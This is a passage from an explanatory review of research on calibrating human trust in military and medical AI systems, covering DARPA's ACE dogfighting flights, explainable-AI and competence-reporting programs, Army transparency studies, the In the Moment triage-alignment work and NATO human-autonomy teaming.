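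To measure trust, the researchers had the pilot work on a mission commander's task while software handled the dogfight, and a tracker in the helmet recorded where the pilot was looking. A pilot who trusts the software can concentrate on the commander's task instead of repeatedly checking on the fight or taking over. SoarTech led the first phase of this work and, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021), modelled trust from the pilot's interactions with the system combined with physiological data.

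Javorsek also wanted to measure flight hours per disengagement, which is how long the software flies before the pilot takes over. Developers of self-driving cars use a similar figure in miles. But complacent pilots would raise this number too, so it needs a separate measure of how well the software is flying. Another difficulty Javorsek noted was that car developers had hundreds of vehicles on public roads, while the Air Force had one or two suitable test aircraft.

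SoarTech tried to supply that separate measure, which researchers need to tell whether a pilot trusts the software too much or too little. Taylor describes a virtual-reality cockpit that showed pilots an estimate of the software's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, so that they could adjust their trust to match. The estimate proved hard to compute, and Taylor thought it would be useful only if it was reliable. Pilots did find it useful to see a simpler indicator of whether their aircraft was attacking or defending.

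The trust experiments then moved to real aircraft, two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa with cockpit sensors that recorded the pilots' physical responses. According to *Automating Flight Control*, the AI generated commands that a safety pilot carried out. The evaluation pilot therefore felt real manoeuvres, but may have found it easier not to intervene because the safety pilot was at the controls.

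The most informative published results on pilots' trust come from a closely related experiment, reported in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022). Nine pilots flew nine short combat scenarios in live flight, and each did a mission manager's task while monitoring an autonomous agent in a dogfight. The researchers inferred trust from three measures they could compute during the flight: how often pilots disengaged the agent, how often they looked across to check on it, and their mental workload.

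This was an advance on questionnaires because operators did not have to stop to answer questions. But Highland and colleagues validated the measures against conventional self-reports, so the new method still depends partly on the old one. They also left to future work the main question for calibration, which is whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low.

### The X-62A flights

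In December 2022, software from four ACE teams flew a full-size fighter for the first time. The aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and accept commands from AI agents. It flew against simulated opponents over several days, with a safety pilot aboard who could take control. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions no major problems but notes some differences from the simulations. Pilots took part in a trust event in simulators in January 2023, and DARPA planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year.

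In September 2023 the X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The test team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. During the dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI. Demonstrations continued in 2024. In May, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reported that the AI had flown with Frank Kendall, then the Secretary of the Air Force, aboard. His flight may have reassured people without adding much evidence that the AI was safe.

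It is encouraging that the test pilots never used the switch, because their job was to intervene if something went wrong. But 21 flights is a small sample. Even if none had needed intervention, the system could still need it in about 13% of flights, at 95% confidence (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). The software also changed so much between flights that they were not 21 trials of the same system. A pilot who had learned when to worry about one version might have been wrong about the next.

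Officials declined to release the AI's record of wins and losses, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. ACE's manager, Ryan Hefron, said that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the testing. That is fair if the aim was to show that AI could fly safely near another aircraft. But the record matters for calibration, because if the AI lost most of its fights, a pilot who never took over was relying on it too much, even if it flew safely. Although the program's stated purpose was trust, the public account of the dogfights is mainly about safety, and neither Breaking Defense nor Kohler reports a measurement of the pilots' trust.

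*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, January 2026) reports further results on trust, from an experiment that ACE partly funded. The experiment tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and other combat tasks. In live flight, the system increased the pilots' trust and task performance and reduced their workload. The performance gain is good evidence that the system helped. The increase in trust is harder to judge, because the autonomous agents' control of the aircraft was only simulated. More trust in such an agent is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted it too little before.

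### From one test aircraft to a fleet

Only one X-62A exists, and Javorsek had argued that the Air Force needed whole squadrons to collect enough flight hours. VENOM, a joint program that began under ACE, has started to provide them by converting ordinary F-16s. Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that pilots began flying the modified aircraft in June 2026 to check the new equipment, and that an AI agent took control in flight about a month later. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can use a switch to change between human and AI control. According to DARPA (2026), the conversion doesn't change the jet's core software, which should make it easier to repeat on other F-16s.

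More aircraft will produce more flight hours and more disengagements to study. Hours per disengagement alone would not be enough to measure over-reliance and under-reliance, but researchers could calculate both from real flights if the records also show what the AI was doing at each disengagement and whether it would have recovered without help.

*AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the X-62A completed 27 AI-controlled intercepts against a T-38 jet over eight flights in April 2026. The AI used a live infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated target information. This makes the tests more realistic, but it also gives pilots a new kind of error to watch for, because the AI can fly well while following a bad sensor reading.

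DARPA will use the VENOM aircraft in its next air-combat program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which moves from dogfights to combat beyond visual range. DARPA plans to test several AI agents in live flight and to prepare for pilots who command teams of uncrewed aircraft. Trust will probably be harder to calibrate in these conditions. A pilot in a dogfight can judge the AI by looking out of the canopy and feeling the aircraft turn, but a pilot directing distant aircraft against an enemy out of sight has to rely mostly on displays, which may depend on the same sensors as the AI.

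James Valpiani, who managed AIR at the time of the July flights, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in war and how trustworthy it would be. His successor, Patrick Highland, was the lead author of the 2022 study that measured pilots' trust in the autonomy but did not establish how much of that trust was warranted.

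## Trust through explanations and stated limits

Several defence programs have tried to give operators calibrated trust by displaying either the reasons for a decision or how likely the system is to get it right.

### DARPA's Explainable AI program

DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021. Deep neural networks were often the most accurate machine-learning systems but also the hardest to understand, and DARPA wanted versions that could explain their outputs. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the aim as enabling users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI. The program was meant for users such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's alerts to pursue, or an operator choosing which missions to give a drone.

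Eleven teams built explainable systems, using three broad strategies:

- Deep explanation modifies a neural network so that it also produces reasons. A team at Raytheon BBN matched units inside an image network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Its software could then report that an object was a bicycle because it had both.
- Interpretable models have a structure that people can follow, such as a list of rules or a diagram of causes.
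- Model induction means experimenting on a trained network and building a simpler model of how it behaves. A team at Charles River Analytics added and removed concepts to see which ones changed the network's output.

The Naval Research Laboratory, the program's independent evaluator, prepared a framework for testing these systems with users. Users would do a task using the explainable system with full, partial and no explanations, and using a conventional system that cannot produce explanations. The comparison with the conventional system matters because making a network explainable may make it less accurate, so users might do better with explanations than without them but better still with the conventional system.

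The framework separately measured four easily confused effects of explanations. Experimenters asked users how satisfied they were with an explanation, tested whether they could predict what the system would do in new situations, scored their performance on the task, and checked whether they knew when to rely on the system. A user could find an explanation clear and satisfying and still mispredict the system's behaviour.

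The Charles River team reported its final user study in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021). Participants played a small custom game in StarCraft II, a strategy video game, first alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper after seeing explanations of its behaviour. The explanations improved participants' understanding of the AI and their performance with it. Participants could also improve with practice in a design like this, but the team found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations.

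This was a good result in favourable conditions. The team deliberately made the helper useful in some situations and poor in others, so participants had a strong incentive to learn its weaknesses. An analyst with hundreds of alerts to clear may have less patience for learning them.

### What later user studies found

The networks that XAI's teams explained, image classifiers and game-playing agents of the late 2010s, are now mainly of historical interest. The question of how explanations affect people remains more relevant, and later findings have been less encouraging.

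*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment that Bansal and others published in 2021, with more than 1,500 participants. People who saw an explanation for each recommendation were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong. People and AI together did better than the AI alone, but they might have done just as well without the explanations. In a study with 60 participants, meaningless explanations made it harder for people to tell how well an AI was performing.

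AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023), a summary by researchers who ran their own user studies, concluded that popular general-purpose explanation methods did not improve people's performance on the real tasks that had motivated the methods. But *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, found that results for trust, understanding and joint performance often conflicted, and attributed this mainly to differences in how researchers ran their evaluations. The StarCraft result may well be sound, but it is weak evidence that a different explanation would help a different user.

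### Systems that report their own competence

An operator may not need to know why a system works if the system can report when it won't work. In January 2019, DARPA announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) program, which aimed to develop systems that continuously assess their own performance and report the results to the people working with them. The program's manager, Jiangying Zhou, wanted a machine to be able to report to its partner which conditions it performs well in and which it has little experience of.

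Many classifiers already attach a score to each answer, such as a 93% probability that a picture shows a cat. DARPA's *CAML*, which describes a program with a broader aim, lists what existing systems could not communicate: their strategy for a task, how completely their training had covered it, what might influence their actions, and how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions. A crew could use such information to decide whether to send the machine.

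For example, a drone that identifies vehicles might report its competence in three kinds of weather. Testers could then show it 350 new images and compare its reports with the outcomes.

| Weather | Reported chance of a correct answer | Images | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 200 | 188 (94%) |
| Dust | 80% | 100 | 62 (62%) |
| Snow | Too little experience to estimate | 50 | 20 (40%) |

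The report for clear weather is accurate, and the warning about snow was justified. The report for dust is wrong by more than chance can explain. If the drone had an 80% chance on each image, testers would expect 80 correct answers, give or take 8. Someone who gets 70% right by eye should ignore the drone in dust, but a sensible operator who believed the reported 80% would over-trust the drone, defer to it, and get about eight fewer answers right in every hundred.

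Testers also need to check that the reports distinguish good conditions from bad ones. The drone was right on 83% of the 300 images with a numerical estimate. If it had reported 83% for every image, its average report would have been correct, but the reports would not have helped anyone decide when to rely on it. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, penalises both reports that don't match the actual success rate and reports that don't separate good conditions from bad. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the reported chance and o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The drone scores 0.127, even with its mistake about dust, while reporting 83% every time would score 0.139. Correcting the dust estimate to 62% would lower the drone's score to 0.116.

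This check works only for conditions the testers thought to include. It also assumes the drone detects when conditions change. Testers can test this assumption by leaving some conditions out of the training data and seeing whether the reported competence falls when those conditions appear.

### The Army's transparency model

The US Army Research Laboratory tried to work out what a display should contain. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, started from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Their model has a matching level of information for each:

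1. The system's current state, goals and proposed actions. A driverless supply vehicle might show that it is heading for a depot and proposes to turn left.
2. Its reasoning and the constraints it considered, such as a flooded road ahead.
3. Its predictions and their uncertainty, such as a ten-minute delay and an 80% chance of getting through.

An operator in a hurry might manage with just the proposed turn and the predicted delay, without the reasoning. Chen and colleagues were also clear that better information should lower people's trust in a system if it reveals that the system is unreliable.

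In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), the Army team tested the second level. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles, one crewed and two uncrewed, while watching for threats. A software agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route, and some of its recommendations were wrong. The team measured complacency mainly by how often participants accepted the wrong ones.

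Wright and colleagues assigned each participant to one of three versions of RoboLeader's messages. One recommended a change of route, and another added a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The most detailed version also gave the age of the information, such as one hour. In a first experiment, participants had information about their current route but none about the alternative. Adding the reason reduced complacency and improved their choice of routes, without making the work feel harder. When the messages also gave the age of the information, participants did about as badly as those given no reason.

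The age of a report is ambiguous, because fog reported an hour ago may have cleared. An analysis of eye movements in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) suggested why two groups performed poorly. Participants given no reasons were probably complacent, while those given the most detail were probably overwhelmed. Both groups reported more trust in RoboLeader than the group that performed best, so a designer who used a trust questionnaire to choose the display would have rejected the best one.

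In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants information about both routes. This time, reasons had little overall effect on complacency. They seemed to hurt people who had scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency to be complacent, while low scorers coped better.

Other experiments on the model had better results. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), the Army team's review of its own research, describes an agent that planned missions for several uncrewed vehicles. College students accepted good plans and rejected bad ones most accurately when they saw all three levels, and their workload did not increase. In a replication that separated uncertainty from the other predictions, participants again performed best with the fullest display, but they took longer to respond.

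Showing uncertainty was less useful with a simulated robot that carried an infantry squad's supplies. Participants compared four displays while watching for threats. Adding predictions improved their understanding of the robot and their trust in it, but adding uncertainty brought no further benefit. The choice of display accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in trust. Uncertainty may have helped more in the planning experiments because the students had to accept or reject each plan and could use the uncertainty information to decide, whereas participants in the robot study only had to keep track of the robot.

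### Objections to explanation as a route to trust

An explanation can raise trust without being accurate. Gunning and Aha describe how a second neural network could be trained to write explanations for the first, much as software writes captions for photographs, but these explanations would not identify the features the first network used. The second network might write that the first recognised a bicycle by its wheels and handlebars when the first had actually responded to the cycle lane underneath. A tester could check by covering the wheels and seeing whether the answer changes, but an operator who sees only the explanation cannot tell whether it is accurate.

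Describing an AI system as explainable may be enough to raise people's trust in it, even if they never see an explanation. Ashoori and Weisz (2019), in *In AI We Trust*, gave 320 people written descriptions of AI systems that would help to plan meals or set prison sentences. Participants gave higher trust ratings when the description included a statement that people could examine the model and understand its decisions. The systems were imaginary, so nobody could examine a model or know whether its decisions would be good, and the ratings are weak evidence about whether people would rely on a real system.

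Another problem is that different audiences need different explanations. Tate points out that the explanation that best helps an operator will generally not be the one that best supports a regulator's decision. A driver may need a symbol for a flooded road, while an official approving the vehicle needs to know how often the vehicle mistakes a puddle for a flood. Wright and colleagues' second experiment suggests that even operators with the same task can differ in what helps them.

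Explanations also take time and attention. Chen and colleagues expected more information to increase workload, and cited John Lee's suggestion that integrated displays might reduce it. The evidence so far is inconsistent. The Army's experiments mostly found no increase in workload, but the 2018 review cites a study by Helldin and others in which information about sensor accuracy improved target classification but slowed decisions and increased workload. A delay of a few seconds may be acceptable in planning a patrol but not in responding to an approaching missile.

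Tate replies that explanations are useful precisely when they improve appropriate reliance or increase confidence in claims about a system's trustworthiness. On this view, researchers don't have to settle whether explanations are good in general. They can test an explanation's effect on reliance by giving it to some operators and not others, including cases where the machine is wrong, and comparing how often each group accepts right and wrong outputs.

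Whether an explanation improves decisions can depend on the machine's accuracy as well as on the explanation. Suppose an explanation makes operators accept 10 percentage points more of the right outputs and 20 points more of the wrong ones, and that they are right 70% of the time when they reject an output and do the work themselves. The explanation would then reduce correct decisions by about 4 per 1,000 if the machine is right 80% of the time, but increase them by about 13 per 1,000 if it is right 90% of the time. A test team would therefore have to repeat the comparison after a major software update, which could change the machine's accuracy.

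Tate's point about confidence needs qualifying, because Ashoori and Weisz's participants became more confident without any evidence. Tate's definition of assurance requires confidence to be justified. An explanation meets that standard if it helps an official discover something they can check, such as that a vehicle detector relies on the road surface and will probably fail in snow.

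## Trust as willingness to delegate a decision

Testers can calculate over-reliance and under-reliance only if someone knows which of the machine's outputs were right, and for some decisions nobody does. DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) program has mainly studied battlefield triage, in which a medic with too many casualties has to decide whom to treat first. Two experienced medics may choose differently, and the outcome may not show which of them was right.

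In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (2024), Matt Turek, who managed the program in its early years, defined trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. AI researchers often treat technical performance, such as an error rate, as the basis for trust. ITM instead looks at human characteristics that developers could build into an algorithm, such as tolerance for risk or a tendency to follow rules. Its hypothesis is that people will be more willing to delegate to a system that decides as they would. The program calls a system "aligned" if it matches a particular person's way of deciding.

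### Decisions without an answer key

According to DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), a decision is difficult when people with good judgement would choose differently, there is no single correct option, and the decision-maker is short of time, unsure of the facts and faces conflicting values. An AI that makes such decisions can't be tested in the usual way, by comparing its outputs with agreed answers.

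DARPA took its alternative from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of a tumour lies, so researchers collect outlines from many of them. If the software's outline falls within the experts' range over many trials, the researchers call the software comparable to a human. ITM planned to do the same with triage decisions.

That standard tests whether a system decides as some competent professional would. The program's trust experiments have mostly tested whether a system decides like the person judging it. A system matched to a medic who makes unusual decisions could pass the second test and fail the first.

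DARPA divided the work among several teams, which it listed in *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). Raytheon BBN and SoarTech measure how people decide. Kitware and Parallax build the algorithms, and CACI runs the evaluation. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses advise on ethics, law and policy.

### Measuring a medic and steering a model

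The researchers start by looking for attributes on which decision-makers differ for reasons other than skill. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe four:

- Merit focus is how far someone prioritises patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far someone prioritises patients who are closely associated with their own unit.
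- Personal safety is how far someone puts their own safety first when in danger.
- Search or stay is how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones they have found.

The list has changed during the program. Earlier versions included fairness, risk aversion and a preference for saving the most lives. As late as September 2025, DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) told companies that no canonical set existed and that "we need to understand what to align to".

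Researchers measure a person's profile with probes, short scenarios that each force a trade-off. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 probes per person for each scenario. They used fewer and smoothed the answers into a probability curve. Unlike a single average, a curve can show that a medic usually tries to save the most lives but sometimes concentrates on the worst injured.

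The next step is to make an AI decide according to a chosen profile. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) did this with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, without retraining them. Their instructions defined an attribute and described how someone high or low in it behaves. They ran each scenario five times with the desired instructions and five times with the opposite ones, counting each answer under the opposite instructions as a vote against the option chosen. On 62 triage scenarios, their best model matched the desired attribute about 83% of the time for high targets and 86% for low ones, compared with about 50% without steering.

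A later method takes the choice away from the language model. In the version described in *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the model scores every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, and a formula picks the option whose scores are closest to the target profile. This reduces the effect of the model's own preferences, which otherwise pull it towards options that score high on moral attributes.

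*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage case in which steering changes which patient a model treats first. A car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. The unsteered model treats the thief first because of the injuries. When steered towards high "moral desert", an earlier attribute similar to merit focus, the same model treats the other person first, on the grounds that this person has more moral merit.

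To see how the distance formula would handle a case like this, suppose the thief also belongs to the medic's unit and the other person does not. The scores below are invented. Medic A's profile is 0.8 for merit focus and 0.3 for affiliation focus, and medic B's is 0.3 and 0.7.

| Option | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the thief first | 0.1 | 0.9 | √(0.7² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.92 | √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28 |
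| Treat the other person first | 0.9 | 0.1 | √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22 | √(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85 |

A system steered to A's profile treats the other person first, and one steered to B's treats the thief. B's system chooses the patient with the worse injuries, but only because that patient is a comrade. The calculation doesn't include injuries. Designers could add medical need as another score, and would surely have to before anyone used such a system on patients.

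Steering also gets less accurate as the profile gets longer, as Adams and colleagues found when they tested their method on public datasets outside medicine. Their best average accuracy was 68%, on a dataset where guessing would get 50%. They used fairly small open models that newer ones have since overtaken, so higher accuracy is probably possible now. McVay and colleagues report that their aligned AI matched real participants' four-attribute profiles significantly better than an unsteered baseline did.

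The researchers then need a number for how closely a system matches a person. Cohn and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions with their average:

D = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

Here p and q are the person's and the system's probabilities of making each kind of choice. D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose a medic favours the more deserving patient in 8 cases out of 10. The divergence from the medic is about 0.01 for a system that does so in 7 cases and about 0.28 for one that does so in 2.

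This measure compares overall habits, so it can miss disagreements about particular patients. If a medic and a system each favour the more deserving patient in 5 of the same 10 cases, D is 0, even if they choose differently in every case.

Finally, participants read the decisions of several anonymous decision-makers, rate how much they trust each one, and say whether they would delegate to it. In their experiments, Cohn and colleagues did not tell participants whether a decision-maker was a human or an AI, a sensible precaution because many people have strong opinions about machines making life-and-death decisions.

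### What the evaluations found

In the first structured test of the hypothesis, Cohn and colleagues ran a trial with a total of 32 medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics. It used two attributes: how much someone values saving the most lives, and how much weight they give to a patient's later quality of life. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The team thought it had used too few probes and that the scenarios had not made the trade-offs clear enough.

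The researchers revised the scenarios and repeated the study. This time alignment predicted trust and delegation for saving the most lives, but the results for quality of life were weak or inconsistent. They then developed a new way of scoring the attributes and applied it to the same data, and alignment predicted trust for both attributes. The new scoring may well be better, but changing a measure after a disappointing result can produce a relationship by chance, so the rescored result needs to be confirmed with new participants.

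McVay and colleagues provide stronger evidence, using other attributes. They recruited 75 people, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report results for 64 military medical participants. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions from an AI close to their profile, an AI far from it and an unsteered baseline.

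Participants gave higher trust ratings to systems whose decisions were more like their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems differed on one attribute and 0.23 when they differed on several. Both correlations were statistically significant, but this similarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

The results for choices between systems look much more impressive. When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. Each one-unit rise in the alignment measure multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned system by 2.75 (the odds ratio). For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either, that would raise the chance from 50% to about 73%.

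Alignment explains little of the variation in the ratings but determines many of the choices. To see how both can be true, suppose one medic rates the aligned system 4.2 out of 5 and the baseline 4.0, while a stricter medic rates them 2.2 and 2.0. Both prefer the aligned system, but most of the variation in their ratings comes from how strict they are.

The 85% figure shows which of the two AIs participants preferred, but not whether they were willing to delegate, since even a medic who would never let a machine do triage had to pick one. DARPA's 2022 plan included a human triage professional as a control. Given how the program defines trust, it would be even more informative to let participants keep the decision themselves.

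McVay and colleagues also tested the profiles in virtual reality, a more realistic setting where participants could move around and act more freely. Participants' profiles predicted the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated. This is good evidence that the probes measure habits of decision-making and not just how people answer multiple-choice questions.

### The move to cyber defence

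DARPA originally planned a second phase on mass-casualty triage. When that phase began in April 2025, it also covered cybersecurity, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. The program raised its target for how often aligned systems should be chosen over a baseline from 60% to 85%. It also aimed for "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which nobody supervises individual decisions.

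Cyber defenders have to balance confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping it accessible). If an intruder reaches a hospital's records server, disconnecting the server protects the patients' data but leaves their doctors without it. Competent defenders could reasonably disagree about what to do.

Some of the triage attributes, such as moral merit, do not apply to servers and so will not carry over to network defence. This is one reason DARPA is asking small companies to look for attributes that predict trust in many domains. Kitware is testing defence agents in simulated networks and adding a step that predicts which attributes matter in a given situation.

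Cyber defence is useful for research on trust because researchers can use a simulation to measure whether the intruder got any further and how long the doctors were without their records. They could therefore check both whether people delegate to the systems that defend the network best and whether they delegate to the ones that share their priorities.

### Is similarity a good reason to delegate?

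People may trust a system that agrees with them even when their own judgement is poor. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports an ITM pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training, so their agreement is very weak evidence that a triage decision is good. They still gave higher trust ratings to a decision-maker that made the same triage choices as they did. The correlation was about .15 among people recruited through Reddit and .22 among those from a paid-task website, which is similar to the figure for military medics. Whether the decision-maker explained its choices made no statistically clear difference.

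The program responds that alignment supplements competence. McVay and colleagues describe the goal as "AI beyond competence", and DARPA defines the attributes as influences on a decision that lie outside expertise. This is reasonable if somebody has tested the system's competence separately, but a triage decision usually involves both facts and values. A system that shares all of the medic's values can still be wrong about the factual question of whether a casualty will bleed to death within the hour.

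Suppose one system shares a medic's priorities exactly but misjudges the injuries in 30 cases out of 100. Another misjudges them in only 5 cases but applies different priorities in 10. By the medic's own standards, the second system is wrong in at most 15 cases, so the medic should probably delegate to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* makes a formal argument of this kind and concludes that delegating in a specific context can be the best choice despite significant misalignment, whereas trusting an agent with any problem at all requires nearly perfect alignment of values.

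Many people want a machine to reason like a human when the stakes are high. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose between AIs that were equally accurate but reasoned differently. A clear majority preferred the one that reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person in 5 of 16 domains, including medical allocation and military targeting. However, real systems are rarely equally accurate, and most respondents also rated high accuracy as essential. Keswani and colleagues warn that human-like reasoning may be necessary for trustworthy AI in sensitive uses but is not sufficient to justify using AI there.

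More seriously, some of the attributes conflict with a medic's duties. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which medics treat wounded soldiers. A medic with a high affiliation focus who treats a comrade before a more badly wounded enemy breaks that rule, and so does a system that copies the medic. Experts may disagree about such a case in practice, but it can still have a right answer. Search or stay is a better example of an open question, because the rule does not settle whether a medic should leave one patient to look for others.

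Cohn and colleagues recognise this danger and warn that personalised systems could amplify individual biases, for instance by giving low priority to patients with severe disabilities when the user cares strongly about quality of life. They argue that such systems should complement medical doctrine and never override it. This seems right, but it leaves much less to personalise. If doctrine rules out favouring comrades or punishing the guilty, two of the four attributes in McVay and colleagues' evaluation should hardly ever affect the order of treatment. An instructor could still use a high score on either attribute to identify a medic who needs more training.

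The program has had ethics advisers from the start, whom DARPA assigned to provide legal and moral expertise and oversee an ethical development process. Several of them joined the researchers on the podcast *When should machines decide?* (2024) to discuss whether it matters that an AI reflects trustworthy people's morals. In its description of the episode, DARPA says the aim is AI that "we're willing to trust" without being foolish to do so. The delegation experiments measure only whether people are willing to trust the AI. The evaluators McVay and de Visser also make this distinction in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems* (2025), writing that researchers need to find out both whether aligned systems are better and whether users trust them more.

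Similarity may even make misplaced trust harder to notice, because a medic is unlikely to spot mistakes that come from blind spots the system shares. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that a human-aligned AI will often need to estimate how much people overtrust it and push back if necessary. A triage system might, for example, point out when a user's usual priorities would lead to treating a less urgent patient first. This would probably lower the system's alignment score, and perhaps its trust ratings.

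McVay and colleagues suggest another use for AI, as a patient's advocate that brings the patient's priorities about lifestyle and treatment into medical decisions. The case for similarity is stronger here because patients normally have a right to decide about their own care, whereas a medic has no comparable right to choose which stranger gets treated first based on personal preferences.

In 2023, DARPA reported that Turek expected the research to support both full automation and systems that a human could override. An override is a limited safeguard, because a medic who delegates decisions about one patient in order to treat another is not reviewing each choice and may learn of a bad one only after the first patient has deteriorated.

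It is also unclear whether people would delegate as readily when lives depended on the decision. Smith and colleagues call for experiments in military exercises or emergency drills, and for longer studies that follow users after the AI has made mistakes. In such an exercise, medics could hand some casualties to the system and treat the rest themselves, or treat them all. Observers would record how often the medics delegated and how often they took a casualty back, and independent doctors would judge whether the patients received acceptable care.

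## Trust within human-machine teams: NATO and its members

In human-autonomy teaming, people and autonomous systems share a task and adjust to each other while they do it. For example, a pilot might lead three uncrewed aircraft that search separate areas, swap areas when one runs low on fuel, and send the pilot pictures of anything they cannot identify. Teaming differs from delegation, in which a medic, for instance, hands triage decisions to a system and turns to other work.

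Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021) write in *IMPACTS*, a paper from Canada's defence research agency and air force, that trust in a simple tool depends almost entirely on how well it performs. When a machine has more freedom to choose its actions, they expect trust in it to resemble trust between people, which depends on integrity as well as capability. They also distinguish a person's general attitude to automation, which is fairly stable, from trust in a particular system, which can rise or fall during a single mission. Distrust harms a team because members recheck each other's work, share less information and divide the workload unevenly.

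Hou and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Nathan McNeese and others examined teams that combined people with an autonomous agent. The worst-performing teams trusted the agent less than the other teams did. Low trust may have hurt their teamwork, or a struggling team may have had more reason to doubt the agent. Trust also fell over time at every level of performance, which fits poorly with Wood's view that familiarity makes people trust opaque machines.

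Researchers, including Abbass and colleagues, often add that trust in a team has to be mutual. Since a machine has no attitudes, in practice this means software that estimates how far to rely on its human partner. If an operator has been awake for twenty hours and is answering much more slowly than usual, the software might ask for confirmation before carrying out an unusual order. Somebody has to decide beforehand how far the software may question a tired officer's orders. Testers also need to check its estimates of people as carefully as its estimates of targets.

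### NATO's research groups

HFM-247, a working group under the Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) panel of NATO's Science and Technology Organization, studied human-autonomy teaming through "dynamically adjustable collaboration", in which people and machines shift work between them as conditions change. *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, an update that NASA researchers wrote for the group, recommended automation that communicates in a more human, goal-directed way and shows the reasoning behind its recommendations, with the aim of calibrating people's trust.

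NASA also tested this with software that recommends where an airliner should divert in an emergency. *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task* describes a ground station with features based on three principles: the operator can question the software as well as receive its advice, can see its reasoning, and directs how the work is divided. Participants rerouted aircraft in response to problems such as bad weather and medical emergencies, with and without these features, and the results suggested both advantages and disadvantages. Because the researchers switched the features on together, the comparison can't show which of them helped. The task was also civilian, so no enemy was jamming the radio or feeding the software false weather reports.

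HFM-300, a symposium on the same subject held in England in 2018, brought together research from across the alliance. Its evidence was only as good as the separate studies presented because, unlike DARPA's evaluators, it did not give competing teams the same task and score them.

More recent advice concerns whole organisations. At a workshop on human-machine teaming, a research group gave seven recommendations to NATO C2COE, a centre that advises the alliance on command and control. Two were to design teaming into the whole organisation instead of fitting it to old structures afterwards, and to rethink traditional hierarchies so that roles, authority and the level of autonomy can change where appropriate. The group also said that mutual trust is founded on "system literacy", which roughly means knowing what a system can and cannot do, and that crews should learn this in realistic scenarios.

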